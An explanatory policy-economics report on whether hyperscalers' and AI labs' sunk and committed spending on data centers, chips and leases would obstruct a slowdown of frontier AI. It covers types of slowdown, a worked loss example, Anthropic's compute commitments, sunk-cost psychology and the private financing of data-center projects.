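# Sunk capital and financial exposure as obstacles to slowing frontier AI development

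## The claim and the money behind it

Frontier AI development means training and improving the most capable AI models. It needs enormous amounts of computing equipment, and a few companies provide much of it. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta are called hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud data centers. They build their own AI models, and some also rent computing to AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 these companies are spending more than ever on chips, buildings and power equipment, and they have signed contracts for years of further spending.

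In the same year, legislators, researchers and even the heads of the labs called for slower frontier development, mostly because they doubt that anyone can keep much more capable systems under control. A slowdown here means any policy or choice that makes frontier development slower than it would otherwise be. One worry about all such proposals is that too much money now depends on continued progress for anyone to carry them out.

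### A chain of four links

The worry has four steps. First, some people in the industry expect AI to match or exceed people at most work within a few years, and this expectation justifies committing very large sums now. Second, those commitments give shareholders, lenders, landlords, chip makers and others something to lose from a slowdown. Third, these parties resist a slowdown, and fourth, their resistance changes what governments or labs decide.

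Short timelines explain the commitments only if companies are spending a large part of the money because they expect far better AI. If they would have built the same data centers to serve today's customers, investors still have a great deal at stake, but their returns depend on selling AI and only partly on improving it.

The commitments create losers only if the slowdown destroys value. Whether it does depends heavily on its design, since a data center can keep serving users with existing models after a lab stops training new ones.

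Those who would lose from a slowdown also have to find it worthwhile to resist. An investor who fears a slowdown can sell instead, and a company running short of cash might even welcome an agreement under which all its rivals spend less.

The hardest step to show is that resistance to a slowdown changes decisions. A government might refuse to slow AI because it fears falling behind China, in which case the investors who also objected did not change the decision. Good evidence would be a decision that would have gone the other way if less money had been at stake.

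Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a short version of the argument in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who has the authority to stop an AI project. They point to the money behind the labs, including computing deals that the news outlet The Information puts at up to $517 billion for Anthropic alone, and write, "That capital bets on speed." They argue that capital "will not let the companies slow down either," because nobody can take back what companies have already built and investors have priced the rest on the same bet.

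Having money at stake does not by itself give investors a veto, and Rosenbacke and colleagues name no investor who stopped a lab from slowing down. The same passage also offers a different explanation, that a lab pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while its rivals carry on. That would be a problem even for a lab with very patient investors. The equipment already in place is also an odd reason to keep going, because its price is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. Slowing down would save the money not yet spent, which is an avoidable cost.

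Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is more careful about how strong the obstacle is. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how states could halt dangerous AI development. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse, or almost impossible to reverse. Five of the fifteen are political, and two of those concern money.

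Barnett rates "societal dependence and public support" as difficult to reverse. As AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the visible downsides of restraint grow, and investors put large sums into projects on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. Barnett's example is the current data center buildout. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint but gives their influence a milder rating, reversible. Only technical developments, such as more efficient training methods or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, get the worst rating.

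On Barnett's account, money is a real obstacle, though not among the most permanent ones. But Barnett also marks dependence and company influence as worsening each other, so influence that a government could reverse today may help create dependence that it can't easily reverse later. The ratings are also judgments, not based on past cases. "Dependence" covers both people who rely on existing AI and investors who rely on better AI arriving. A halt to training wouldn't affect the models people already use, which is why Barnett wants any restraint to let existing systems keep running.

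### Money spent, money owed and money forecast

The amount at stake depends on whether the money has already been spent, is committed by contract, or is only an analyst's forecast. News coverage often confuses the three.

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure was over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to the running tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That brought the year's total to over $515 billion and the four companies' all-time total to over $2 trillion. Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the quarter.

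The companies expect to finish 2026 at $720 to $740 billion. In a narrower estimate cited by Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in the United States at about $600 billion this year, which is roughly 2% of GDP and a tenth of all business fixed investment.

This pace of spending is using up the companies' cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow.

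Contracts for future spending take two main forms. A purchase commitment is a promise to pay for computing, equipment or energy in later years, and the buyer owes some of that money even if it never uses what it agreed to buy. A lease that has not yet started is a promise to rent a building, usually a data center still under construction. The table gives figures for September 30, 2026, mostly from the company filings that Sean (2026) reviewed in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*. The Microsoft lease figure is from June 30 and comes from a separate reading of the filings.

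| Company | Purchase commitments | How the company counts them | Leases not yet started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | Contract maximums where price or volume can vary; includes open purchase orders | $130.5 billion |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | Only contracts it cannot cancel; variable deals at their minimum | $355.7 billion |
| Amazon | $159.6 billion for property and equipment, plus $94.8 billion for energy, content and software | Leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel; variable deals at their minimum | $164.9 billion |
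| Microsoft | No total published | | $329.1 billion |

The companies' purchase figures cannot be meaningfully added together, because Alphabet reports close to the most it could owe and Amazon close to the least. Even so, they show how fast the commitments are growing. Axios cites a Financial Times count of nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments at six hyperscalers. A crude sum for the three companies that publish figures is now more than $1.6 trillion.

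Much of the money is also not due soon. Alphabet has to pay $213 billion of its total within twelve months. Meta owes $167 billion by the end of 2027 and $287 billion after that.

Leases have grown even faster. Sean (2026) calculates in *Leases Not Yet Commenced* that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle now report a total of about $1.3 trillion in leases that have not started. Meta's total grew by more than a quarter in three months, and Alphabet's by more than half. A tenant pays nothing until the landlord hands over the finished building with its power connected, and some handovers are as late as 2036.

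The best-known total comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Fed counted more than $3 trillion of obligations that seven large technology firms do not show as debt. The firms are Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom. The Fed warned that the total is not directly comparable with debt because it adds up payments due over decades at face value.

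The newsletter article *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the number from the seven firms' filings for mid-2026. It includes $1.93 trillion in contracts for purchases and supplies, $1.14 trillion in leases that had not begun, and only $115 billion in guarantees of other companies' obligations. The total is an upper limit, because the guarantees pay out only if something goes wrong, such as a tenant's insolvency, and some buildings are counted twice. For Meta's Louisiana campus, the total includes both the rent and Meta's guarantee of what the buildings will be worth when the lease ends. Nvidia's $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts presumably pay largely for chips that other firms on the list intend to buy.

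The ceiling is too low in another respect. It covers only the seven firms, leaving out the labs and developers, and it stops at June. Nvidia has since signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a single campus in Ohio.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI capital expenditure from 2026 to 2031 will reach about $7.6 trillion across computing, data centers and power. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) compares that figure to almost a quarter of one year's US GDP. Companies have not committed this money, though people often repeat the number as if they had. Even if every dollar of the Fed's $3 trillion were AI investment due before the end of 2031, which is far too generous an assumption, adding it to everything the hyperscalers have spent so far this year would still leave about half of Goldman's total neither spent nor under contract.

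If AI development slowed, companies would keep whatever part of the $7.6 trillion they have not yet promised, so nobody would lose the full amount. The suppliers and builders who were counting on those orders would miss out on that money.

### Short timelines or present demand?

Executives defend this spending to shareholders by talking about customers. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of "superintelligence" in the hyperscalers' quarterly results, found none for Amazon or Alphabet in October 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that the company still has "demand that exceeds supply." Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that revenue grew 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Microsoft trimmed its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries of outside capacity.

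The equipment's lifespan fits this account. About 65% of what Alphabet invests in technical infrastructure goes into servers and networking gear, which generally have useful lives of six years. To order a server, a company needs to believe that customers will pay for computing into the early 2030s, but not that AI will transform the economy by then.

Still, present demand is hard to separate from expectations of short timelines. The labs are big cloud customers, and they rent computing capacity based on what they expect from models they have yet to build. Meta told investors that its Muse model is very expensive to run and that profit depends on making it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That is also a bet on technical progress, though a more modest one.

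Demand from paying users is also less certain than the growth rates suggest. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $47 billion by late May 2026, but Buntz also reports that Uber and Walmart have capped staff spending on AI. Shareholders have doubts too. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, despite the cloud growth.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, proposes using interest rates instead of share prices to gauge what investors believe about AI. He told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that share prices are a poor guide because too many other things affect them. For example, the two leading labs were not yet publicly traded, and competition might keep profits thin even in a world-changing industry.

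Real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be a clearer signal. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save today, and companies that expect fast growth have more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors believed the lab leaders who talk of growth of 5% or 10% or more, real rates would be near 10%.

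Judging by interest rates, investors do not appear to expect very fast growth from AI. Real rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, but Halperin attributes only some of that to the hyperscalers' construction. The MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of over 0.1 percentage points around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that very fast growth was coming.

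This is decent evidence that the average bond investor doesn't expect transformative AI soon. It is weaker evidence about the few dozen executives and lab investors who decide on data centers, because bond prices reflect the views of a huge market and theirs may be quite different.

The first step of the claim looks overstated for the hyperscalers, who can point to customers waiting for capacity, and more plausible for the labs. The later steps can still hold even if the first is overstated, because a lender with money in a half-built data center stands to lose it whatever the borrower believed about superintelligence. But if much of the return comes from selling today's AI, the loss depends largely on whether a slowdown lets those sales continue.

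### Five kinds of slowdown

A *training pause* stops companies from training more capable models but leaves existing ones in use. Barnett describes an international version, in which states forbid training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that would help anyone get around the limit. Data centers could still earn money from inference, which means running trained models for users, and the losses would fall on capacity meant for training and on investors who had paid for growth. In the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems. It has not become law.

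A *construction moratorium* bans new data centers but lets existing ones keep running for any purpose, including training. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal bill to halt construction of new AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. Some Republicans also support the idea. Axios reported that in Pennsylvania's 2026 race for governor, the Republican candidate campaigned on halting data center development, and the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, responded with an order that places strict new requirements on developers but does not ban development. A moratorium could make finished data centers more valuable by making computing scarcer. It would hurt developers and chip makers, and because tenants generally pay nothing before handover, landlords and their lenders could bear much of the loss on unfinished buildings.

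*Testing and licensing rules* allow development to continue once someone outside the company has checked it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor with the power to stop a project, first under a contract with the lab and eventually by law. This would cause some delay, although they insist that they are not asking anyone to slow down. They would also have labs publish how long they take to build a system alongside how long anyone takes to check it. For investors, supervision would usually mean a later launch, but they would lose much more if the supervisor refused outright.

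*Agreed pacing* is the labs' 2026 term for slowing capability gains together so that safety work can catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promoted the idea in September. Because every lab would slow at once, none would lose its place to the others, but spending could still fall. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market."

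A *full shutdown* turns off models that people already use. Barnett treats it as a last resort for states that cannot trust any method of monitoring chips. They would power the chips down and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might come close to a full shutdown, depending on how courts and regulators read it. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that this would criminalize AI already on the market. Income from inference would then stop along with training, and the owners of a finished AI data center would have to find another use for it.

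## What a slowdown would cost a company that has already built or promised to pay

Economics textbooks teach that a sunk cost, such as the price of a finished data center, should not affect a choice. The owner should look only at what it can still earn and what it can still avoid spending. For an owner facing a slowdown, that gives a simple formula:

*Loss = discounted income if development continues − discounted income under the slowdown − avoidable cost saved*

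A slowdown costs the owner the revenue it loses minus the costs it avoids, which are electricity, staff and any equipment it has not yet bought. Both amounts are discounted, meaning that future money is converted to its value today. At a rate of 10%, $1.10 due next year counts as $1 now. If the discounted avoided costs are larger than the discounted lost revenue, the owner gains from the slowdown.

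The money a company has already spent on construction does not change how much it would lose from a slowdown. Let I be discounted income, C discounted future costs and S the sum already spent. The owner ends up with I₁ − C₁ − S if development continues and I₂ − C₂ − S if it slows. The difference is (I₁ − I₂) − (C₁ − C₂), which does not include S. A company that paid twice as much as its neighbor for an identical site would therefore lose the same amount from a slowdown.

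The amount spent is still a reasonable first estimate of the loss on a new site, because companies build when they expect income to at least cover the price. The estimate becomes unreliable as the equipment ages or if the equipment can do other paid work. Money is sunk only to the extent that the owner can't resell what it bought, and any sale price reduces the loss because it counts as income under the slowdown.

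### Payments that are still to come

Debt and purchase commitments fit awkwardly into this formula. If a company owes $8 billion a year whatever happens, it owes that in both futures, so the payment cancels just as the construction bill did. Only the part that the company can get out of counts as a saving. But a future payment needs cash on the day it falls due, which last year's spending does not. The company stays solvent only while this holds:

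*income − running costs + cash and new borrowing ≥ fixed payments*

A fall in income can break this condition long before income reaches zero. Shareholders may then lose everything, and lenders, landlords and suppliers take the rest of the loss. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026), the European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that large technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments can have the economic effects of debt even when they aren't classified as debt under accounting rules.

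Two owners can lose the same amount from a slowdown and have very different reasons to fight it, because a loss that gives a rich company a bad year might put a heavily indebted one out of business.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are all illustrative. A one-gigawatt site has just opened at a cost of $50 billion, with $35 billion spent on chips and networking and $15 billion on land, buildings and power equipment. The site earns $14 billion a year and costs $2 billion a year to run. The chips last six years, and for simplicity the building is worth nothing after that. The owner borrowed $35 billion at 10% and repays about $8 billion a year. The discount rate is also 10%.

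If development continues, the site's remaining income after running costs is worth $52.3 billion today, only slightly more than the site cost to build. Suppose a training pause cuts income by a quarter because the owner has to rent former training capacity to inference customers at a lower price. Suppose also that a construction moratorium raises rents by 15%, and that a full shutdown ends all income and running costs.

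| | Income per year | Loss in today's money | Cash left per year after running costs and debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development continues | $14.0 billion | | $4.0 billion |
| Training pause, inference allowed | $10.5 billion | $15.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Construction moratorium | $16.1 billion | Gain of $9.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Full shutdown | Nothing | $52.3 billion | Shortfall of $8.0 billion |

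The size of the losses doesn't depend on the $50 billion construction bill or the debt, but the debt determines who bears them. The shareholders' stake, which is the site's value minus the debt, falls from $17.3 billion before the pause to about $2 billion after it, while the lenders still get every payment. In a full shutdown the owner defaults within a year unless a parent company pays, and the lenders lose up to $35 billion.

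The 25% drop in income under a training pause is the least reliable number in the table. The owner can keep paying its lenders only if income falls by less than about 28%, so a slightly larger drop would cause a default. Even a site that already served only inference customers could lose income, because if every lab stopped training at once, a great deal of freed capacity would come onto the rental market and push down prices. But the hyperscalers told investors in October that customers were queuing for computing, and if that is still true, those customers could absorb much of the extra capacity.

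Now suppose that a moratorium arrives while the site is unfinished, when the owner has spent $15 billion on the building but hasn't ordered the chips. The owner gives up income worth $52.3 billion (assuming the site could have opened at once) but saves the $35 billion it would have spent on chips, so it loses $17.3 billion. If it had already signed a chip order that it couldn't cancel, and could resell the chips at 80% of their price, it would lose $24.3 billion. The loss is $7 billion larger because the owner committed to buying the chips before it needed to.

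### Who gains from a construction moratorium

No government has yet imposed a moratorium large enough to show how much scarcity would raise rents for existing computing capacity, but the premium companies already pay for immediate access gives some indication. Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and rented $5.0 billion of it under short-term contracts. The company said this computing "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The higher price was one of the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

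This evidence is indirect, because part of any short-term premium pays for the freedom to leave. It also comes from a market in which labs are training as fast as they can. A moratorium combined with a training pause would reduce demand as well as supply, so rents might not rise at all.

Chip makers and construction firms would lose from a slowdown. In the example, each unbuilt site costs its suppliers $35 billion in equipment sales. A supplier that keeps 70 cents of each dollar after manufacturing costs would lose $24.5 billion in profit, more than the developer loses on the unfinished building. Suppliers would recover some of those sales because owners would still replace old chips in existing buildings, and if nobody could add more powered floor space, owners would have a strong reason to fill it with the most efficient chips available. Construction firms have no such replacement business.

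Because of these gains and losses, data center companies cannot be relied on to act as a bloc. A hyperscaler with many finished sites could benefit from a ban that ruins a developer with three half-built ones.

### How long chips keep earning

Companies spread the price of a chip over its assumed useful life and charge a share of it against profit each year. This charge, called depreciation, accounts for money already spent, so it does not appear in the loss formula. The number of years the chip will earn income does matter, and investors disagree sharply about it.

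Alphabet assumes its servers will last six years, but other companies use different figures. In 2025 Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its assumption for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the true figure is two to three years, and that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years based on experience, and that chips it sold in 2020 were still running at high utilization.

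Recent deals support the longer estimates of chips' working lives, at least while computing is scarce. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all the capacity at Colossus 1, an Elon Musk data center that had opened in 2024 and held more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, so it was paying for chips up to two years old. An old chip becomes worthless when its electricity costs more than customers will pay for its output, and that happens sooner when cheaper, faster chips are available.

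In the example, a full shutdown destroys $52.3 billion of value on opening day, $29.8 billion when the chips have three years of life left, and $10.9 billion when they have one. If the chips had been able to last only three years from the start, the site would have been a terrible investment at $50 billion, but a shutdown would also have destroyed much less value. If AI chips wear out or become outdated quickly, then, the industry's exposure to any one generation of equipment should fade within a few years.

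Hyperscalers order more chips every quarter, so their total financial exposure has grown even as older equipment ages. If a government announced a slowdown two or three years ahead, owners would have time to stop buying more equipment and could avoid much of the loss. Labs could also use that time to train as much as possible.

In *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports that Anthropic leases chips for five years but has power and data center arrangements with initial terms of 20 years. Some of these arrangements require Anthropic to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it, and to cover fuel costs without a cap. If Anthropic didn't renew its chip leases after five years, it could still owe money for the power.

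### Stopping training while inference continues

In the example, letting existing models run is worth $37.1 billion, the difference between $15.2 billion and $52.3 billion. Barnett proposes a training ban that would allow this, because current models are not yet catastrophically dangerous and because letting them run reduces "the material and political costs of restraint."

The ban would also need much less policing if it applied only to training. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on only a few. Inspectors could watch a limited number of large data centers and leave small users alone.

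The arrangement depends on inspectors being able to tell training from inference without seeing too much of a company's business. Barnett thinks the tools for this are still prototypes and would need to withstand a state's attempts to fool them. If rival governments don't trust the tools, a training ban could turn into a full shutdown. Research on monitoring chips could therefore reduce the financial cost of a slowdown more than any compensation scheme, though Barnett does not put a price on it.

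Timing matters for the same reason. Barnett argues that if a lab trains a catastrophically dangerous model before a ban takes effect, governments would have to monitor or restrict inference too, including on small clusters. Waiting could then raise the cost of a slowdown even if companies bought no more chips. Barnett also warns that the line between training and inference depends on current methods and may blur.

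Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much computing capacity a training pause would free up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, about a quarter of the company's $8.9 billion total compute and infrastructure expense. Most of the remainder presumably went to research and training. Anthropic says that it has consistently had more demand than it could serve, so it could sell some of the freed capacity to customers, but probably not three times what it sells them now, at least not at today's prices.

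### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its filings beforehand describe one lab's commitments in unusual detail. The October 26 version left the total blank, so readers added up the parts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Other readers got lower totals, mainly because the filing's categories overlap and each reader counted different ones.

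The first official total for Anthropic's commitments was $895.4 billion, in an amendment on November 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a second amendment, on November 10, raised it to $900.9 billion. The final prospectus kept that figure. Nearly all of it is for computing and the infrastructure to support it. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

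Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion on June 30, 2026. Over the same six months, its commitments under leases that had not yet started grew from about $50.2 billion to about $321.4 billion, while it spent only $482 million on property and equipment. Other companies own most of the property and equipment it uses, and they rely on its promise to pay when they borrow.

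How firm that promise is varies from contract to contract. The firmest are with three cloud companies, to which Anthropic owes minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the terms:

| Supplier | Minimum owed | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Anthropic spends less, it pays the difference |
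| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | None, unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right; Anthropic also pays any difference |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Breach by Microsoft, or any block of capacity that it has not delivered |

These minimums come to $276.2 billion, or about 31% of the total in the first amendment. Anthropic also has five-year leases worth $125.2 billion, before interest, for a program called Anthropic Direct. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing inside them.

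Anthropic Direct also leaves the company some room to slow down. Anthropic's stated strategy is to secure data center space early and delay the larger spending on chips until its needs are clearer. Chips are the most expensive part of a site, so a slowdown before Anthropic ordered them would save it a lot of money.

### Exits from the contracts

Commitments that a party can already terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met total $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the commitments in the first amendment. For example, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $34.9 billion of a contract with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility, and another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to find financing. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027.

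The easiest contracts to leave are Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that Anthropic could leave both agreements by the end of May 2027. If Anthropic paused training after that, it could avoid paying SpaceX around $37 billion a year.

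SpaceX would then need another customer. In June it told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing was so scarce. SpaceX had a reason to say this, since it was arguing that its business did not depend heavily on Anthropic and that it therefore didn't have to publish the contracts. The claim is believable if Anthropic alone cancelled, but much less so in an agreed pause, when every lab that might take over the chips would be cutting back too.

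The exits that Sean and Cape Fear Advisors describe depend on notice, breach, late delivery or unmet conditions. None of them lets Anthropic stop paying because a new law limits training. US contract law can sometimes excuse a party when a government order makes performance impracticable. A full shutdown might meet that standard, but a training pause probably would not, because renting computers would still be legal and useful for inference.

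A construction moratorium could be better for Anthropic than for its suppliers. Anthropic's $213.8 billion in commitments is subject to conditions, including a supplier's ability to get regulatory approvals. If a moratorium blocked an approval, some of those commitments might never take effect, and the developer would be left with a partly built site and no tenant.

### Customers who can leave and forecasts that can miss

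Anthropic has promised to pay much more than its customers have promised to pay it. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. That is less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace.

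So far customers have shown no wish to leave. Rijo notes that Anthropic's measure of existing customers' spending compared with a year earlier was about 900%, and revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter. But because customers can leave easily, a pause by Anthropic alone would be far more dangerous for the company than an agreed one. If rivals kept improving their models, customers could move to them within weeks, while Anthropic would still owe most of its computing bills. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow its own development unless the industry does so together. Its contracts would give it a financial reason for that position, whatever its other motives.

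In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei described how ordering too much computing could bankrupt Anthropic. Companies have to reserve data centers one to two years before they need them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, so in theory it could have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." Fortune reported that being wrong about the growth rate by one year would be enough to cause this.

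Amodei was explaining here why Anthropic had not placed such an order, not confessing that any delay would sink the company. Two months earlier, he had said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. But the commitments have since grown several times over, and according to the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay them.

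Anthropic's available funds give a rough idea of how much delay it could withstand. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale it closed on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026) and a concurrent private placement raised almost $118 billion more for the company before fees, bringing the total to roughly $250 billion.

Suppose that a pause freezes revenue at the third quarter's pace, about $68 billion a year. Suppose also that Anthropic uses none of its exits, signs no new contracts and keeps its other cash costs at around $23 billion a year. Computing payments would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, but the money would still last until close to the end of 2030. If revenue instead fell by half, the money would run out around the middle of 2029.

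These numbers are crude, and lenders and suppliers would get nervous well before the company ran out of money. Still, the numbers suggest that a one-year training pause would not bankrupt the company if its customers stayed, and that a pause of several years would force it to renegotiate its contracts or shrink. Shareholders would lose money much sooner, because growth would stop and the share price depends on it.

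### Do people really ignore sunk costs?

Everything so far assumes that owners weigh only future costs and returns. Psychologists have good evidence that people often let past spending influence them too. The best-known experiments are in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985). In one, participants imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor brought out a better one. When they read that the project was 90% complete and had used up most of its $10 million budget, 41 of 48 chose to spend the last $1 million on it. When another group considered spending $1 million on the same plane, with no mention of past investment, only 10 of 60 agreed.

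Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which they sold theater season tickets to 60 people, charging each person either the full price of $15 or one of two discounted prices, chosen at random. In the first half of the season, the people who had paid full price went to an average of 4.1 of the five plays, and the discounted groups went to about 3.3. Within months, in the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed significantly.

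In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a financial executive allocating a company's research money between two divisions. Some chose which division would get the first $10 million, and others were told that a predecessor had chosen. After learning how the chosen division had done, each student split another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The other groups gave it between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment and attributed it to people's need to justify their own decisions.

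Later studies support a weaker version of both findings. The Many Labs project, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, tested a simple sunk-cost question on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Participants said they would be more likely to sit through a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The difference was reliable but modest, around 0.3 standard deviations.

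Results are less consistent when people make repeated choices or spend their own money. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) had participants hunt for treasure in a computer game and found only a small and erratic tendency to stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) sold water purifier in Zambia at randomly varied prices and found no sign that paying more made households use it more. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) looked for Staw's effect in seven comparisons with 365 participants and found little of it.

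Sunk costs can sway boards too, even though boards have more at stake than students and usually more advice. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks recognized and wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. That fits the idea that people defend their own past decisions, though new managers also have a selfish reason to declare losses early and blame their predecessors.

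Politicians use sunk-cost arguments. Arkes and Blumer quote senators who defended an unfinished waterway in 1981 by arguing that stopping would waste the money already spent. This may show only that such arguments appeal to voters, since the senators could have had other reasons to want the waterway.

For AI, the experiments apply best to executives who personally approved very large orders and would have to admit they were mistaken. Even there the fit is imperfect, because participants in these studies were putting money into failing projects, while frontier AI is growing fast. A lab could slow down for safety reasons without deciding that its data centers were a bad investment. The experiments apply even less to a legislature, which didn't choose the chips or pay for most of them. If a government refuses a training pause because of the money, the reason is more likely to be the future income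 that companies and their backers would lose than the money already spent.

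## Lenders, insurers and pension savers who would share the losses

Much of the money for data centers comes from outside the technology companies. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' extra computing needs would cost roughly $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with outside investors providing more than half. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, expects most of the borrowing to come from private credit, meaning loans that come from investment funds instead of banks and aren't publicly traded. Many of these investors manage other people's savings, so a government considering a slowdown might worry about pensions and insurance policies as well as technology shares.

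### Who owns and funds Meta's Hyperion site

Hyperion is a two-gigawatt data center campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of it to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept the other 20%. The resulting joint venture, Beignet, is a special-purpose vehicle, meaning a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it.

In October 2025 Beignet raised about $27 billion by selling bonds that mature in 2049. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025) describes a private sale to the bond manager PIMCO and a few other investors. PIMCO's funds and client accounts bought the majority, according to their lawyers at Clifford Chance (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Lenders put up about 90% of the project's $30 billion value, but the rating agency S&P still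 rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself, because Meta's rent repays them.

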